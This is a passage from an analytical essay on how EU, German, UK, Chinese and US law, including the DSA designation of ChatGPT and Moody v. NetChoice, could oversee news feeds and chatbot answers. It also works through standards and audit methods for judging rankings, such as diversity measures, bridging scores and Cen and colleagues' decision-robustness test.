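In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission began assessing the figures that month (Euronews, 2025) and was still doing so in April 2026, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the Digital Services Act's top tier.

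By then OpenAI's figure had risen to 159.1 million, three and a half times the threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, the only other search engines in that tier. The companies supply these numbers, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the counting methods. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI confirmed that its figures include only people who use ChatGPT for search, so the chatbot's full European audience is larger.

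ChatGPT was clearly large enough to be designated under the DSA, but it was unclear which category of service it belonged to. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. ChatGPT can search the web, and a written answer is a format, but it is harder to call ChatGPT an intermediary because it writes its own text. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), a legal case for designation published six months before the decision, argued that ChatGPT's search function counts as hosting because it stores users' feedback. This is the weakest step in an otherwise sound argument, since storing what a user typed does not make the answer the user's material. The paper is more convincing in its broader point that the DSA regulates risks and that people use ChatGPT to do what they used to do with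 a search engine.

Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's brief reasoning that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Tobias Mast, a media lawyer quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), considers this reasonable but warns that legislators wrote the DSA with services for third-party content in mind. Chatbots fit that model even less well than ordinary search engines, which already fit it poorly.

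The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform rather than a search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the platform label carries safe harbour, the principle that a company is not liable for what its users upload. Applying it to a chatbot would imply that the model's output is somebody else's content. The search engine label does not fully avoid that problem, because the DSA defines search engines as intermediaries too. The label also leaves open who is liable for a false answer.

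Reports differ on when OpenAI must comply. PPC Land gives the end of December 2026, while *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives both four months and the end of November. The European Commission's page *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets the deadline at four months from notification, "by January 2027", so in early December 2026 OpenAI does not yet have to meet the extra duties.

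### Answers written without a search

Suppose the resident asks ChatGPT whether the town's water is safe. The DSA's top tier clearly applies if the chatbot searches the web, but whether it applies is disputed if the chatbot answers from what the model learned in training. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically determines when a question calls for a web search. The resident does not make that choice and may not notice it. In Stan's election example, a request for the names of local candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

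MLex reported that, before the decision, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers had asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps. The announcement did not settle these questions, and Mast noted on 3 September that the Commission had not yet published the decision itself.

The argument for covering all answers relies on the words "related systems" in Article 34. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could qualify as such a system. They argue that even if it does not, an assessment of ChatGPT's search must examine the underlying model, because the model's training affects which sources it selects and cites.

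Earlier designations give some support to the narrower reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, and PPC Land reports that it designated WhatsApp for its public Channels feature. The user count determines whether the duties apply, not how far they extend, which weakens any argument by OpenAI that a designation based on search users should cover only search. The comparison with messaging is also weak, because the same OpenAI model generates ChatGPT's answers whether or not it has searched, while Snapchat's private messages are written by people to each other.

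The narrow reading would also be hard to apply because the decision not to search is part of how the search service works, just as a search engine's decision not to index a site is. If ChatGPT answers the water question from old training data when a search would have found last week's test results, the fault lies in that decision. OpenAI could hardly assess this risk without looking at answers written without a search. The Commission can therefore reasonably ask for evidence about such answers even if it never designates the chat function separately, though a court might disagree.

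Some of the duties are hard to apply to chatbots. Very large services must offer a version of each recommender system that works without profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that letting users switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier sessions might satisfy this requirement. But a user may still mention a pregnancy, an address and a political view within a single conversation, and the chatbot can use all of them in its next answer.

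Chatbots from other companies can come under the DSA through the services they are built into. Google's AI Overviews are part of a search engine that the Commission designated in 2023. Grok is built into X, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems in January 2026. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that large models could fall under the DSA when companies integrate them into a designated service. A stand-alone chatbot with no web search has no such connection, so the DSA's top tier does not clearly reach it, however many people rely on it.

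### Other legal routes

Germany's rule comes closest to addressing the newspaper's complaint. Its Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, covers "media intermediaries", including search engines and social networks, with more than a million monthly users in the country. They must publish the main criteria they use to select and present content, and how they weight those criteria. Those with a particularly strong influence on whether people find journalism also may not discriminate against it. Discrimination means systematically departing from the published criteria without good reason, or using criteria that unfairly hinder a news provider. The provider can complain to a state media authority.

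A feed that openly ranks by predicted engagement could rank the lead-pipe story low while following its own criteria, so the newspaper would have to show that the criteria themselves are unfair. EU law is another obstacle. In November 2023, in a case about a similar Austrian law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state may not impose general duties of this kind on online services based in another member state. Most large platforms have their European offices in Ireland.

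Competition law treats ranking as a form of market power. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) use the title term for a platform's power to steer users' choices when businesses depend on it to reach those users. Authorities have trouble controlling this power after the fact because a ranking reflects continuous design choices rather than a single exclusionary act. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a top position is due to relevance, payment or the platform's own interests.

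The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 therefore sets rules in advance for companies it calls gatekeepers, including a ban on ranking their own products above rivals'. Franck and Peitz conclude that the Act protects certain choices and access rights but does not regulate recommendation power as such. The Act could help the newspaper if a search engine favoured its own news service, but not if a match report outranked the water story. The Digital Markets Act did not cover ChatGPT when the Commission designated the chatbot under the Digital Services Act, though Vermeulen and Lemoine think that could change.

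The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates models and particular uses of AI. It requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it defines those risks mainly by the models' capabilities. The European Parliament wanted to classify the recommender systems of very large platforms as high-risk, but the final text dropped this. The Act treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, a category that would not normally include a general search tool that influences votes by accident. For models inside a designated platform or search engine, the Act's preamble generally relies on the DSA's risk assessments.

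The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search engines and services on which users share content, but its main duties concern illegal material and harm to children. Parliament removed proposed duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) describes stand-alone chatbots as in a grey zone under both this law and the DSA. A misleading but lawful answer about lead in tap water would probably fall outside the British duties even if the Act covered the chatbot.

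### The free speech objection

Those who oppose all such oversight argue that choosing what to show people is itself speech. They see a government telling a platform how to rank posts as equivalent to one telling an editor what to put on the front page. They also argue that improving public debate is not a permissible reason for a government to intervene.

In July 2024, the US Supreme Court accepted much of this in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the views they expressed, and Florida had passed a similar law. Both states said they were correcting a bias against conservatives. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024) explains that the Court relied on older cases, including one about a newspaper and one about a parade, to hold that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects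 platforms when they select, promote or demote users' posts. According to National Review, one principle in Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion is that a government cannot justify interference merely by an interest in better balancing the marketplace of ideas.

This principle is a serious obstacle to regulating rankings for the sake of public knowledge. A regulator who ordered a feed to show more local news because residents were badly informed would be giving nearly the same reason the Court rejected. Even if supporters of the order trusted the present regulator, the next government would inherit the same power and might consider local newspapers biased.

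But *Moody* did not protect every feed. The Court returned both cases to lower courts for more detailed analysis. In *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, Goldman (2024) expected a final answer to take years. EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that the Court analysed only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* adds that the majority needed the votes of Justices Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson, who each wrote a separate opinion.

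In an opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Barrett distinguishes two kinds of algorithm. If a company's staff decide to exclude posts promoting a candidate and write software to find them, the software carries out their editorial choice, and the First Amendment protects it. Barrett thought the answer might differ for an algorithm that simply shows users whatever it predicts they will like. X's feed has features of both, since its filters apply the company's rules and its scores mostly add up predicted reactions. A court would have to decide whether giving replies a weight of 5.0 expresses anything.

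Later rulings vary on whether an algorithm's output counts as speech. In August 2024, a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a ten-year-old who died after the app recommended a dangerous challenge, that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech. TikTok therefore lost its immunity under Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for other people's content. In September 2025, another appeals court refused to block most of a Californian law restricting personalised feeds for minors, partly because whether an algorithm is expressive depends on facts the industry had not shown. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

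After these cases, a platform that claims to be an editor may become liable for what it recommends. It also weakens that claim if it tells the public that its feed only reflects what users want.

### Rules about process and rules about content

Defenders of the DSA reply that it regulates process and design. It requires a company to study its risks, submit to audits, open its data and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but it does not specify which lawful posts the company must show. The rights the company must consider include freedom of expression and media pluralism, so removing too much content also creates a risk under Article 34. European human-rights law supports this approach more than American law does, because it permits proportionate limits on speech and protects the right to receive information as well as to impart it.

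The distinction holds for some of these duties. An inspector can check whether a service offers a feed that doesn't use profiling, or whether researchers received their data, without knowing which political side benefits.

The duty to reduce risks to civic discourse under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is hard to enforce without regulating lawful speech. To decide whether a company has done enough, the European Commission needs a view of what healthy discourse is. The DSA's preamble also asks companies to consider content that is lawful but misleading. If the Commission keeps rejecting a company's measures until certain posts become rarer, it has in effect regulated those posts without naming them. A company facing a fine of up to 6 percent of turnover may also demote more posts than the law requires.

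American courts have rejected some process duties on free speech grounds. In 2024, an appeals court ruled against two California laws at a preliminary stage. One required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other required online businesses to assess and reduce the risk that their design exposes children to harmful content, a duty that closely resembles Articles 34 and 35. The court held that both laws probably forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. In *Moody*, as Reason notes, NetChoice also challenged a duty to give users an individual explanation when a platform removes or alters their posts.

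A neutrally worded design rule can still favour one side. A law making chronological order the default would not mention politics, but an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that it would have reduced conservative content on X in 2023. A government that had read the study could adopt the rule for that reason. Reviewers therefore need to consider why an authority chose a design rule and what effect it expected, as well as how the rule is worded.

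American political objections to the DSA combine this worry with a complaint about trade. Verfassungsblog reports that the United States was preparing a trade investigation under Section 301, the provision it has used for tariffs on China, and had imposed visa bans in response to European technology regulation. Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, was among those banned. The charge that Europe singles out American companies looks weak, since PPC Land lists a €120 million fine for X but larger fines for two Chinese-owned marketplaces, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. The separate charge of censorship depends on how the Commission uses its power over civic discourse.

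### When the state does the steering

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, show that good process duties can exist alongside control of content. They require companies to tell users that an algorithm is selecting content, to explain its basic principles, and to let users turn off recommendations or choose ones that do not target their personal characteristics. The DSA imposes similar duties. The Chinese rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values" and to present suitable content in prominent places such as home pages, lists of trending searches and pop-up windows. Services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities.

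In the tap-water example, a Chinese resident could turn off personalisation and still see the official account of the water first. The right to an unprofiled feed protects people from inferences about themselves, but not from a ranking that the state has adjusted for everyone.

Democratic governments can also steer what people find. In November 2020, Germany's health ministry and Google announced that searches for common diseases would show a prominent box with text from the ministry's health portal. A rival portal, NetDoktor, sued, and in February 2021 a Munich court provisionally stopped the arrangement under competition law. The arrangement gave a government department a position on the results page that no private publisher could obtain, however good the ministry's information may have been. NetDoktor could sue because the box was visible and had been announced. An unannounced change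 to the ranking would have been much harder to challenge.

A July 2025 United States executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Both would be reasonable aims if applied evenly, but the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example of a dogma to avoid and gives no comparable example from the political right.

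The order binds agencies as buyers and does not regulate what companies offer the public, and a government may specify what it wants from a product it pays for. The order could still affect public models, because a company that trains one model for all its customers might find it cheaper to meet the government's terms everywhere than to maintain a separate version. The resident's answers would then change too. This is less likely because companies can also adapt a model for the government by changing only its instructions. How far the order has changed public models is unknown.

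### Safeguards against political control

Politicians who direct a regulator can use any of these powers to their own advantage. The DSA requires national regulators to act with complete independence, but the Commission, which supervises the largest services, also makes policy and negotiates trade. Verfassungsblog calls this the system's main weakness because it lets the Commission adjust enforcement for diplomatic reasons and exposes it to foreign pressure. In August 2024, while the Commission was investigating X, Breton published a letter to Elon Musk before Musk's live interview with Donald Trump, warning about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said it had not agreed to the letter's timing or wording. An independent agency would separate such warnings from the power to fine, though it would not guarantee good decisions.

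Publication matters because selection is hard to see. The crisis rules in Article 36, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* reproduces, are a useful model. During a serious threat to public security or health, the Commission can require very large services to act. It must publish the decision, show that the action is strictly necessary, and limit it to three months, extendable by up to three more. The company chooses the measures, but the Commission can make it reconsider any that do not work. If a contaminated reservoir led to such an order, the newspaper could read the order and see when it ended.

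Officials can avoid these limits by making requests in private. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued the US government over its pressure on platforms that had restricted their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the users had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. The newspaper with a low ranking faces the same problem of proof. A duty to publish formal orders should therefore also cover officials' informal requests to change rankings or answers, with short delays where secrecy protects an investigation.

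Courts can check whether an authority has stayed within its powers. Amazon and Zalando, an online fashion retailer, challenged their designations, and the EU's General Court rejected both cases in 2025. But it annulled the Commission's decisions on Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees because the Commission had set the calculation method through the wrong kind of legal act. The companies themselves brought all these cases. A platform that quietly agrees to an official request has no reason to sue, and the publisher it demotes may never learn of the request. Judicial review protects that publisher only if the publisher receives notice and has a right to sue.

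## Choosing the standard for judging a ranking or an answer

A regulator with power over the feed still has to decide what the feed should have done with the lead-pipe story. The Digital Services Act lists media pluralism and civic discourse among the things a very large service can endanger, but it does not specify how many local stories a feed must show or how high to rank them. The regulator therefore needs a standard, meaning a rule for deciding which differences between the system's output and a baseline count as faults.

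No baseline is neutral. Sorting the resident's results by date or alphabetically, for example, would favour some sources over others. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, reject the unfiltered set of options as a benchmark because selecting and ordering are part of the service a platform provides. Mitra (2024), in *Search and Society*, makes a similar point about search engines, which can only estimate what is relevant because they have to infer what a person needs from a few words.

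How an overseer builds the comparison can even reverse the conclusion. Franck and Peitz distinguish between changing only the ranking rule and also allowing businesses to react to the new rule. Suppose a researcher re-ranks last month's posts with local news higher, and residents appear to gain. But if publishers knew that the feed favoured local news, some would put town names into national stories, and much of the gain could disappear.

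### Factual accuracy

Accuracy is the least controversial standard, and it works best on written answers. If a chatbot tells the resident that the water contains 3 micrograms of lead per litre and the company's report gives 13, the answer is wrong regardless of anyone's politics. An overseer can check such claims one by one.

A ranking contains few statements to check. Ten accurate pages about water treatment can push an accurate page about lead pipes off the first screen, and every page would pass an accuracy check. A written answer can also mislead even if it is accurate, for example by quoting the company's low lead figure without the note about the treatment works.

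Accuracy is also hard to enforce across millions of posts. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) argue in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* that if the law punishes platforms for spreading misinformation, they will remove innocent posts to be safe, because nobody can identify misinformation perfectly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are false, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the false posts but also flags 5 percent of the true ones. It would flag 180 false posts and 490 true ones, so nearly three quarters of the flagged posts would be true. The classifier could easily flag the residents' group's report of a danger that no agency has confirmed yet.

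### Diversity of sources and views

Engineers usually measure diversity by how different the items in a list are. This makes sense for an ambiguous search such as "orange", which should return the fruit, the colour and the telecoms company. But a feed of football, recipes and cat videos would also score well, even if it contained no news. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls this kind of variety descriptive diversity and contrasts it with normative diversity, which is meant to serve democratic values.

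People disagree about what democracy requires, so they also disagree about what a diverse feed would look like. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) sets out several types of "democratic recommender". *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) describes four of them and proposes ways to measure each.

On the liberal view, people know best what they need, so a feed should follow their interests and add only the most important public issues, especially around elections. On the participatory view, citizens have a role in public life, so everyone should see the same main topics, in a form they can follow, with opinions shown in proportion to their support. Deliberative democrats want people to reason their way towards agreement, so they favour a calm tone and equal space for competing opinions. Critical theorists think calm and balance can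 hide inequality, and would give more room to marginalised groups, including angry and provocative voices.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues define five measures:

- Calibration compares the topics and difficulty of recommended articles with what the user has read before.
- Fragmentation measures how little the stories shown to different users overlap.
- Activation measures how emotional the articles are.
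- Representation compares the mix of opinions shown with a target mix.
- Alternative Voices measures whether people from minority groups appear more or less often, relative to others, than they do in the available articles.

Representation shows most clearly how the score depends on the chosen view of democracy. Its formula is

Representation = sum over all opinions of p × log(p / q)

where *p* is an opinion's target share and *q* is its share of the recommendations. The result is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. Suppose that, of the available articles that take a side, 80 percent call the town's water safe and 20 percent call it dangerous. The participatory target is then 80/20, the deliberative target is 50/50, and the critical target reverses the original shares to 20/80. With natural logarithms, three possible feeds score as follows.

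| Feed (safe/dangerous) | Participatory target | Deliberative target | Critical target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 50/50 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 20/80 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0 |

The feed with a perfect participatory score has the worst critical score, so a regulator who faults a feed for low diversity is taking a position on what democracy is for. Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider no model better than another and leave the choice to media companies. That works for a newspaper with a declared mission, but a platform under investigation could calculate all the scores and then adopt the model that gives it the best one. A regulator would therefore have to make the platform commit to a model beforehand.

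The score also depends on which articles count as available. If the pool is the roughly 1,700 posts that X's software gathers before ranking, a lead-pipe story that the software never gathered does not affect the score. Somebody also has to label the opinions, a task that Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe as extremely complex even for humans. They suggest using political parties as a substitute, but a dispute about pipes may not follow party lines.

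All the original measures except Fragmentation also ignore order. Fragmentation calculates how much two users' lists overlap down to each position and gives the top positions more weight. With a typical weighting (each position counts 0.9 times as much as the one above), two residents whose long lists share only the top story have a Fragmentation score of 0.74, where 1 means no overlap. If they share only the tenth story, the score is 0.98. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) adapted all five measures to account for rank and tried them on a Microsoft news dataset with six recommendation algorithms.

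Engineers can reach a diversity target once somebody has set one. *D-RDW* (2025) set target values for the mix of articles that news recommenders show, and both its own method and a re-ranking technique met those targets in full. Its method used about a tenth as much energy as neural models.

Mitra objects to the targets themselves. Giving both ends of a political spectrum equal exposure assumes that they have equal merit, which Mitra calls "algorithmic bothsidism". It also reduces politics to a single line with fixed ends. The assumption of equal merit is a serious problem for the deliberative target. If one side of the water debate has laboratory results and the other calls all testing a fraud, a 50/50 feed misinforms people about the evidence. The participatory target is not much safer, because a false belief can be popular. Diversity measures are therefore better suited to disputes about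 values, such as who should pay for new pipes, than to those about facts, such as how much lead is in the water.

### Advice free of the platform's interests

When a resident asks a plumber whether to replace the pipes, the answer should not depend on which supplier pays the plumber a commission. Franck and Peitz apply a similar idea to platforms in *Recommendation Power*. They compare an "independent-advice benchmark" with fifteen other objectives that can lead recommendations to depart from it, including selling placement, keeping users engaged, learning their preferences and exerting ideological influence.

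The fifteen also include public welfare and the platform's own safety, so departing from independent advice is not automatically wrong. For example, a platform has good reason to show a warning to boil tap water even to someone who only reads about football.

Removing the platform's interests does not settle the ranking either. In their later paper, Franck and Peitz give a simple rule for ranking products:

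score = value to the user − *k* × price

Suppose the resident is choosing between two water filters, one worth €100 to them and priced at €80, the other worth €70 and priced at €30. With *k* = 0, the software ranks by value alone and puts the expensive filter first. With *k* = 1, it ranks by value minus price, which is €20 for the expensive filter and €40 for the cheaper one, so the cheaper one comes first. If both filters cost the same to make, *k* = 0 gives the seller's gain as much weight as the buyer's, while *k* = 1 counts only the buyer's. Even a platform with no stake in the sale would have to choose a value for *k*. News stories have no such price, but they take time to read, so a feed has to weigh a long report that teaches the resident a lot against a short one that teaches less.

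This standard is hardest to apply to an ordinary feed, because predicted engagement is both the platform's evidence of what a user wants and its source of advertising revenue. If the company says it ranked the football report first because the resident likes football, and a critic says it did so to sell advertisements, both may be right. Franck and Peitz warn that differences in ranking do not by themselves reveal the reason for them. The standard works better where an overseer can separate the platform's interest from the user's, for example by running the same ranking with and without a bonus for paying publishers.

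An overseer also cannot rely on competition to prevent bad recommendations. *Recommendation Power and Competition* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) models two competing firms that each sell a product and recommend it to consumers. Under some conditions, both firms choose to recommend purchases that lower the combined gains of buyers and sellers. This is only indirect evidence about news feeds, because their users do not pay for each item.

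### Approval across divided groups

Another proposal, known as bridging, is to favour items approved by people who usually disagree with each other. X uses bridging for Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. X shows a note publicly only if people who have tended to rate notes differently agree that it is helpful.

A simple bridging score multiplies the groups' approval rates. Suppose the town is split over whether to pay for new pipes. An angry post attacking the opponents wins approval from 90 percent of supporters and 10 percent of opponents, and the newspaper's story wins approval from 45 percent of each. The angry post has the higher average, 50 percent against 45. But its bridging score is 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1), and the story's is about 0.20 (0.45 × 0.45), so the story ranks first.

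Bridging is attractive because no official has to decide which posts are true or healthy, and one group cannot push a post up by voting for it in large numbers. But both sides might approve of a false post, such as a report that the water is fine, because it would spare everyone the cost. Somebody also has to choose the groups. If the software divides people by national politics, it may miss the division that matters here, between residents of the few streets with lead pipes and everyone else. Posts from those residents could contain strong evidence and still get a low score because most of the town does not want to hear it. People also cannot approve of a post they have never seen, so the software needs another rule for new posts.

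Some political theorists would also reject the aim. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) criticises research on news recommenders for neglecting agonism, which sees lasting conflict as a normal part of democracy. An agonist could object that a feed of things everyone accepts hides the arguments citizens need to have. The deliberative model partly avoids this objection, because it shows people opposing views whether or not both sides like them. Bridging is more useful for choosing among explanations of a familiar issue than for deciding which issues people hear about.

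### What users have chosen

An overseer can avoid deciding what counts as good content by holding a platform to its users' own choices. Cen and colleagues propose requiring a platform's ranked feed to stay close to what the user has agreed to see, such as posts from friends and followed accounts. They chose this approach partly because it would face fewer free speech objections in American courts than a ban on harmful content would.

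Judging a platform by its users' choices has a weakness, because the platform influences those choices. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that reading histories record clicks on articles a recommender had already selected. A feed can therefore get a perfect Calibration score by repeating its earlier selections. Followed accounts have the same problem. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then stayed in those users' chronological feeds. Under Cen and colleagues' proposal, the platform could present those posts as the user's choice.

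An auditor could reduce this problem by leaving out accounts that the user first found through a recommendation, if the company keeps that record. But the standard would still do little for sources the user doesn't know. The resident hasn't heard of the residents' group, so can't have rejected it.

### Testing a feed against its baseline

Cen and colleagues turn user choice into a test that an auditor could run. The test builds on decision robustness, an idea Cen and Shah introduced in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2021). A feed is decision-robust if nobody could confidently tell, from the decisions a person makes after reading, whether they had read that feed or the one it is compared with. The decisions can be about anything, from where to eat to how to vote.

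The auditor doesn't need to observe these decisions. Cen and Shah show that, under certain conditions, a feed has the most influence on an imaginary "most gullible user", who takes every item at face value. If even this user would learn much the same thing from the two feeds, more sceptical readers should also form similar beliefs whichever feed they see.

The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor invents *n* test users, each with a list of followed accounts and past clicks.
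2. For each test user, the platform produces its normal filtered feed and a baseline feed, each with *m* items. By default, the baseline is a random draw from content the user has agreed to see.
3. The auditor shuffles the two feeds so that their labels do not matter, and estimates what the gullible user would learn from each.
4. The auditor measures the difference between the two estimates and compares it with a threshold.

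The threshold is

τ = (2/m) · χ²_r(1 − α)

Here *r* is the number of parameters, the things the user might learn, and α is the false-positive rate, the chance that one test user produces a false alarm when both feeds come from the same source. χ²_r(1 − α), found in standard statistical tables, is the value that a chi-squared variable with *r* degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − α. That variable describes how far apart two such estimates fall by chance. The factor 2/*m* appears because both feeds are samples, and longer samples give more precise estimates.

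The auditor calculates the difference twice:

(θ̂′ − θ̂″)ᵀ I(θ̂′) (θ̂′ − θ̂″) and (θ̂′ − θ̂″)ᵀ I(θ̂″) (θ̂′ − θ̂″)

θ̂′ and θ̂″ are the estimates from the two shuffled feeds, written as columns of *r* numbers, and the raised T turns a column into a row so that the result is a single number. *I* is the Fisher information, which measures how much one item reveals about the parameters. It is large when the items in a feed are nearly all alike and small when they vary. The platform fails if either result is above τ for any test user.

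Suppose the town is about to vote on a measure to replace its lead pipes with public money. The only parameter is the share of items that favour the measure, so *r* = 1. The auditor examines feeds of 100 items and sets α at 0.05, for which the table gives 3.84. The threshold is 2/100 × 3.84, or about 0.077.

In the filtered feed, 62 of the 100 items favour the measure, compared with 50 in the baseline, so the estimated shares are 0.62 and 0.50. The squared difference is 0.12² = 0.0144. For a share θ, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at 0.50 and about 4.24 at 0.62. Multiplying each by 0.0144 gives about 0.058 and 0.061. Both are below the threshold of 0.077, so the platform passes.

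If the auditor examines 200 items instead and finds the same shares, the two results stay the same, but the threshold falls to about 0.038 and the platform fails. With 20 items per feed, the threshold is 0.38, and a filtered feed with 15 favourable items would pass against a baseline with 10. A pass can therefore mean that the sample was too small to reveal a tilt. An auditor should test roughly as many items as people see in the weeks before a vote, because a slight tilt could add up over that period.

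Testing more users also makes the audit less strict about each user's feed. Cen and colleagues require α to be at most 1/*n*, so an α of 0.05 allows at most 20 test users. One false alarm is enough to fail the platform. If the 20 tests are independent, a platform whose filtered and baseline feeds come from exactly the same source would still fail about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reducing this to about 5 percent would require an α of 0.0025. The threshold for 100 items would then rise to about 0.18, and a feed with 69 favourable items would pass against a baseline with 50.

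Cen and colleagues point out that a platform can run the audit on itself first to be certain of passing. This protects it from failing by chance, but only if it knows the test users in advance, in which case it could adjust only their feeds.

### What the audit can miss

A baseline can itself be full of falsehoods. If someone follows only accounts that call water testing a fraud, the baseline will repeat that claim, and the filtered feed must stay close to the baseline. Cen and colleagues accept this and recommend using the audit alongside other rules.

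They also argue that the audit encourages platforms to add variety, even for a user who has shown interest only in conspiracy theories, because varied items lower the Fisher information, which allows a larger difference between the feeds. In their simulation, each item is a single number and the baseline follows a bell curve, so a platform can widen the spread of a feed without moving its average. When the auditor measures a share instead, the platform can't change the spread without changing the share. Suppose 97 of 100 baseline items support a conspiracy theory and the platform reduces this to 85 by adding corrections. The gap is 12 points, as in the pipe example, but the results are now about 0.49 and 0.11, and the platform fails. The audit would then penalise the platform for showing the user other views, so whether it encourages variety depends on how the auditor models the feed.

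That model also determines which differences the audit can detect. A filtered feed could match the baseline exactly, with 50 items for the measure and 50 against, yet leave out the newspaper's report that the resident's own street has lead pipes. The gullible user learns only the share of favourable items, so the audit would find nothing wrong. The auditor could add the share of local news as a second parameter, but this raises the threshold for 100 items to about 0.12. A feed with 66 favourable items would then pass against a baseline with 50, if the share of local news matched and was unrelated to the share of favourable items. Cen and Shah suggest a model just rich enough to reflect how people commonly think, which is sensible but leaves the auditor a lot of discretion. Cen and colleagues recommend standard families of distributions, such as bell curves in several dimensions, but otherwise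 leave the choice of model, test users and α outside the scope of their paper.

The calculation also assumes that a feed's items are chosen independently and count equally. In real feeds, one post affects the choice of the next, and people see items at the top far more often than those at the bottom. A platform could put all 50 favourable items above all 50 unfavourable ones and still pass. An auditor could weight items by how likely people are to see them, but would then need to recalculate the threshold, because weighting reduces the amount of information in a sample.

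Even so, the audit is more useful than asking in general terms whether a feed is biased, because it gives the company and its critics specific numbers to argue about.

### Finding a baseline for a chatbot

A chatbot has no chronological feed of followed accounts to serve as a baseline, so an overseer can instead compare its answer with the passages the service retrieved. If five of eight passages mentioned lead pipes and the answer does not, the overseer can ask why. But this comparison cannot reveal relevant sources that the search failed to retrieve, such as a newspaper article.

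Cen and Shah's original method needs no baseline feed. It compares the outputs for two invented users who are alike except in one respect. One of their examples is a rule that medical advice about COVID-19 should not depend on whether a user leans left or right. An auditor could ask a chatbot about the town's water 100 times as each of two such users, starting a new session each time, and count the answers that mention lead pipes. If 62 answers to one user and 50 to the other mention them, the calculation is the same as for the feed, and the chatbot passes. The assumption of independent draws is more reasonable here than for a feed, because separate sessions do not affect each other as neighbouring posts do.

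A chatbot that never mentioned the pipes to either user would also pass the comparison. The comparison can show unequal treatment, but the overseer still has to check the answers against evidence about the water to find an error that everyone receives.

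## Requiring disclosure to users, the public and researchers

The audit that Cen and colleagues propose needs two feeds for every test user, and only the platform can produce them. Likewise, outsiders can compare a chatbot's answer with the passages it retrieved only if the company hands those passages over. Legislators have written disclosure duties to obtain such material, but a disclosure that helps one audience may be useless to another. The resident needs a short disclosure they can act on, whereas a researcher who wants to know why the lead-pipe story fell in the ranking needs records of many ranking decisions.

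### What platforms tell their users

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. A platform must name at least the most significant criteria, explain why some matter more than others, and describe any options users have to change them.

A typical disclosure statement might tell a user that the feed considers whom they follow, what they have liked and how new a post is. The user can learn from this that software ranks the feed, which many of the Facebook users Eslami and colleagues interviewed did not know. But the statement is the same for every user and every post, so it cannot explain why a particular story ranked low.

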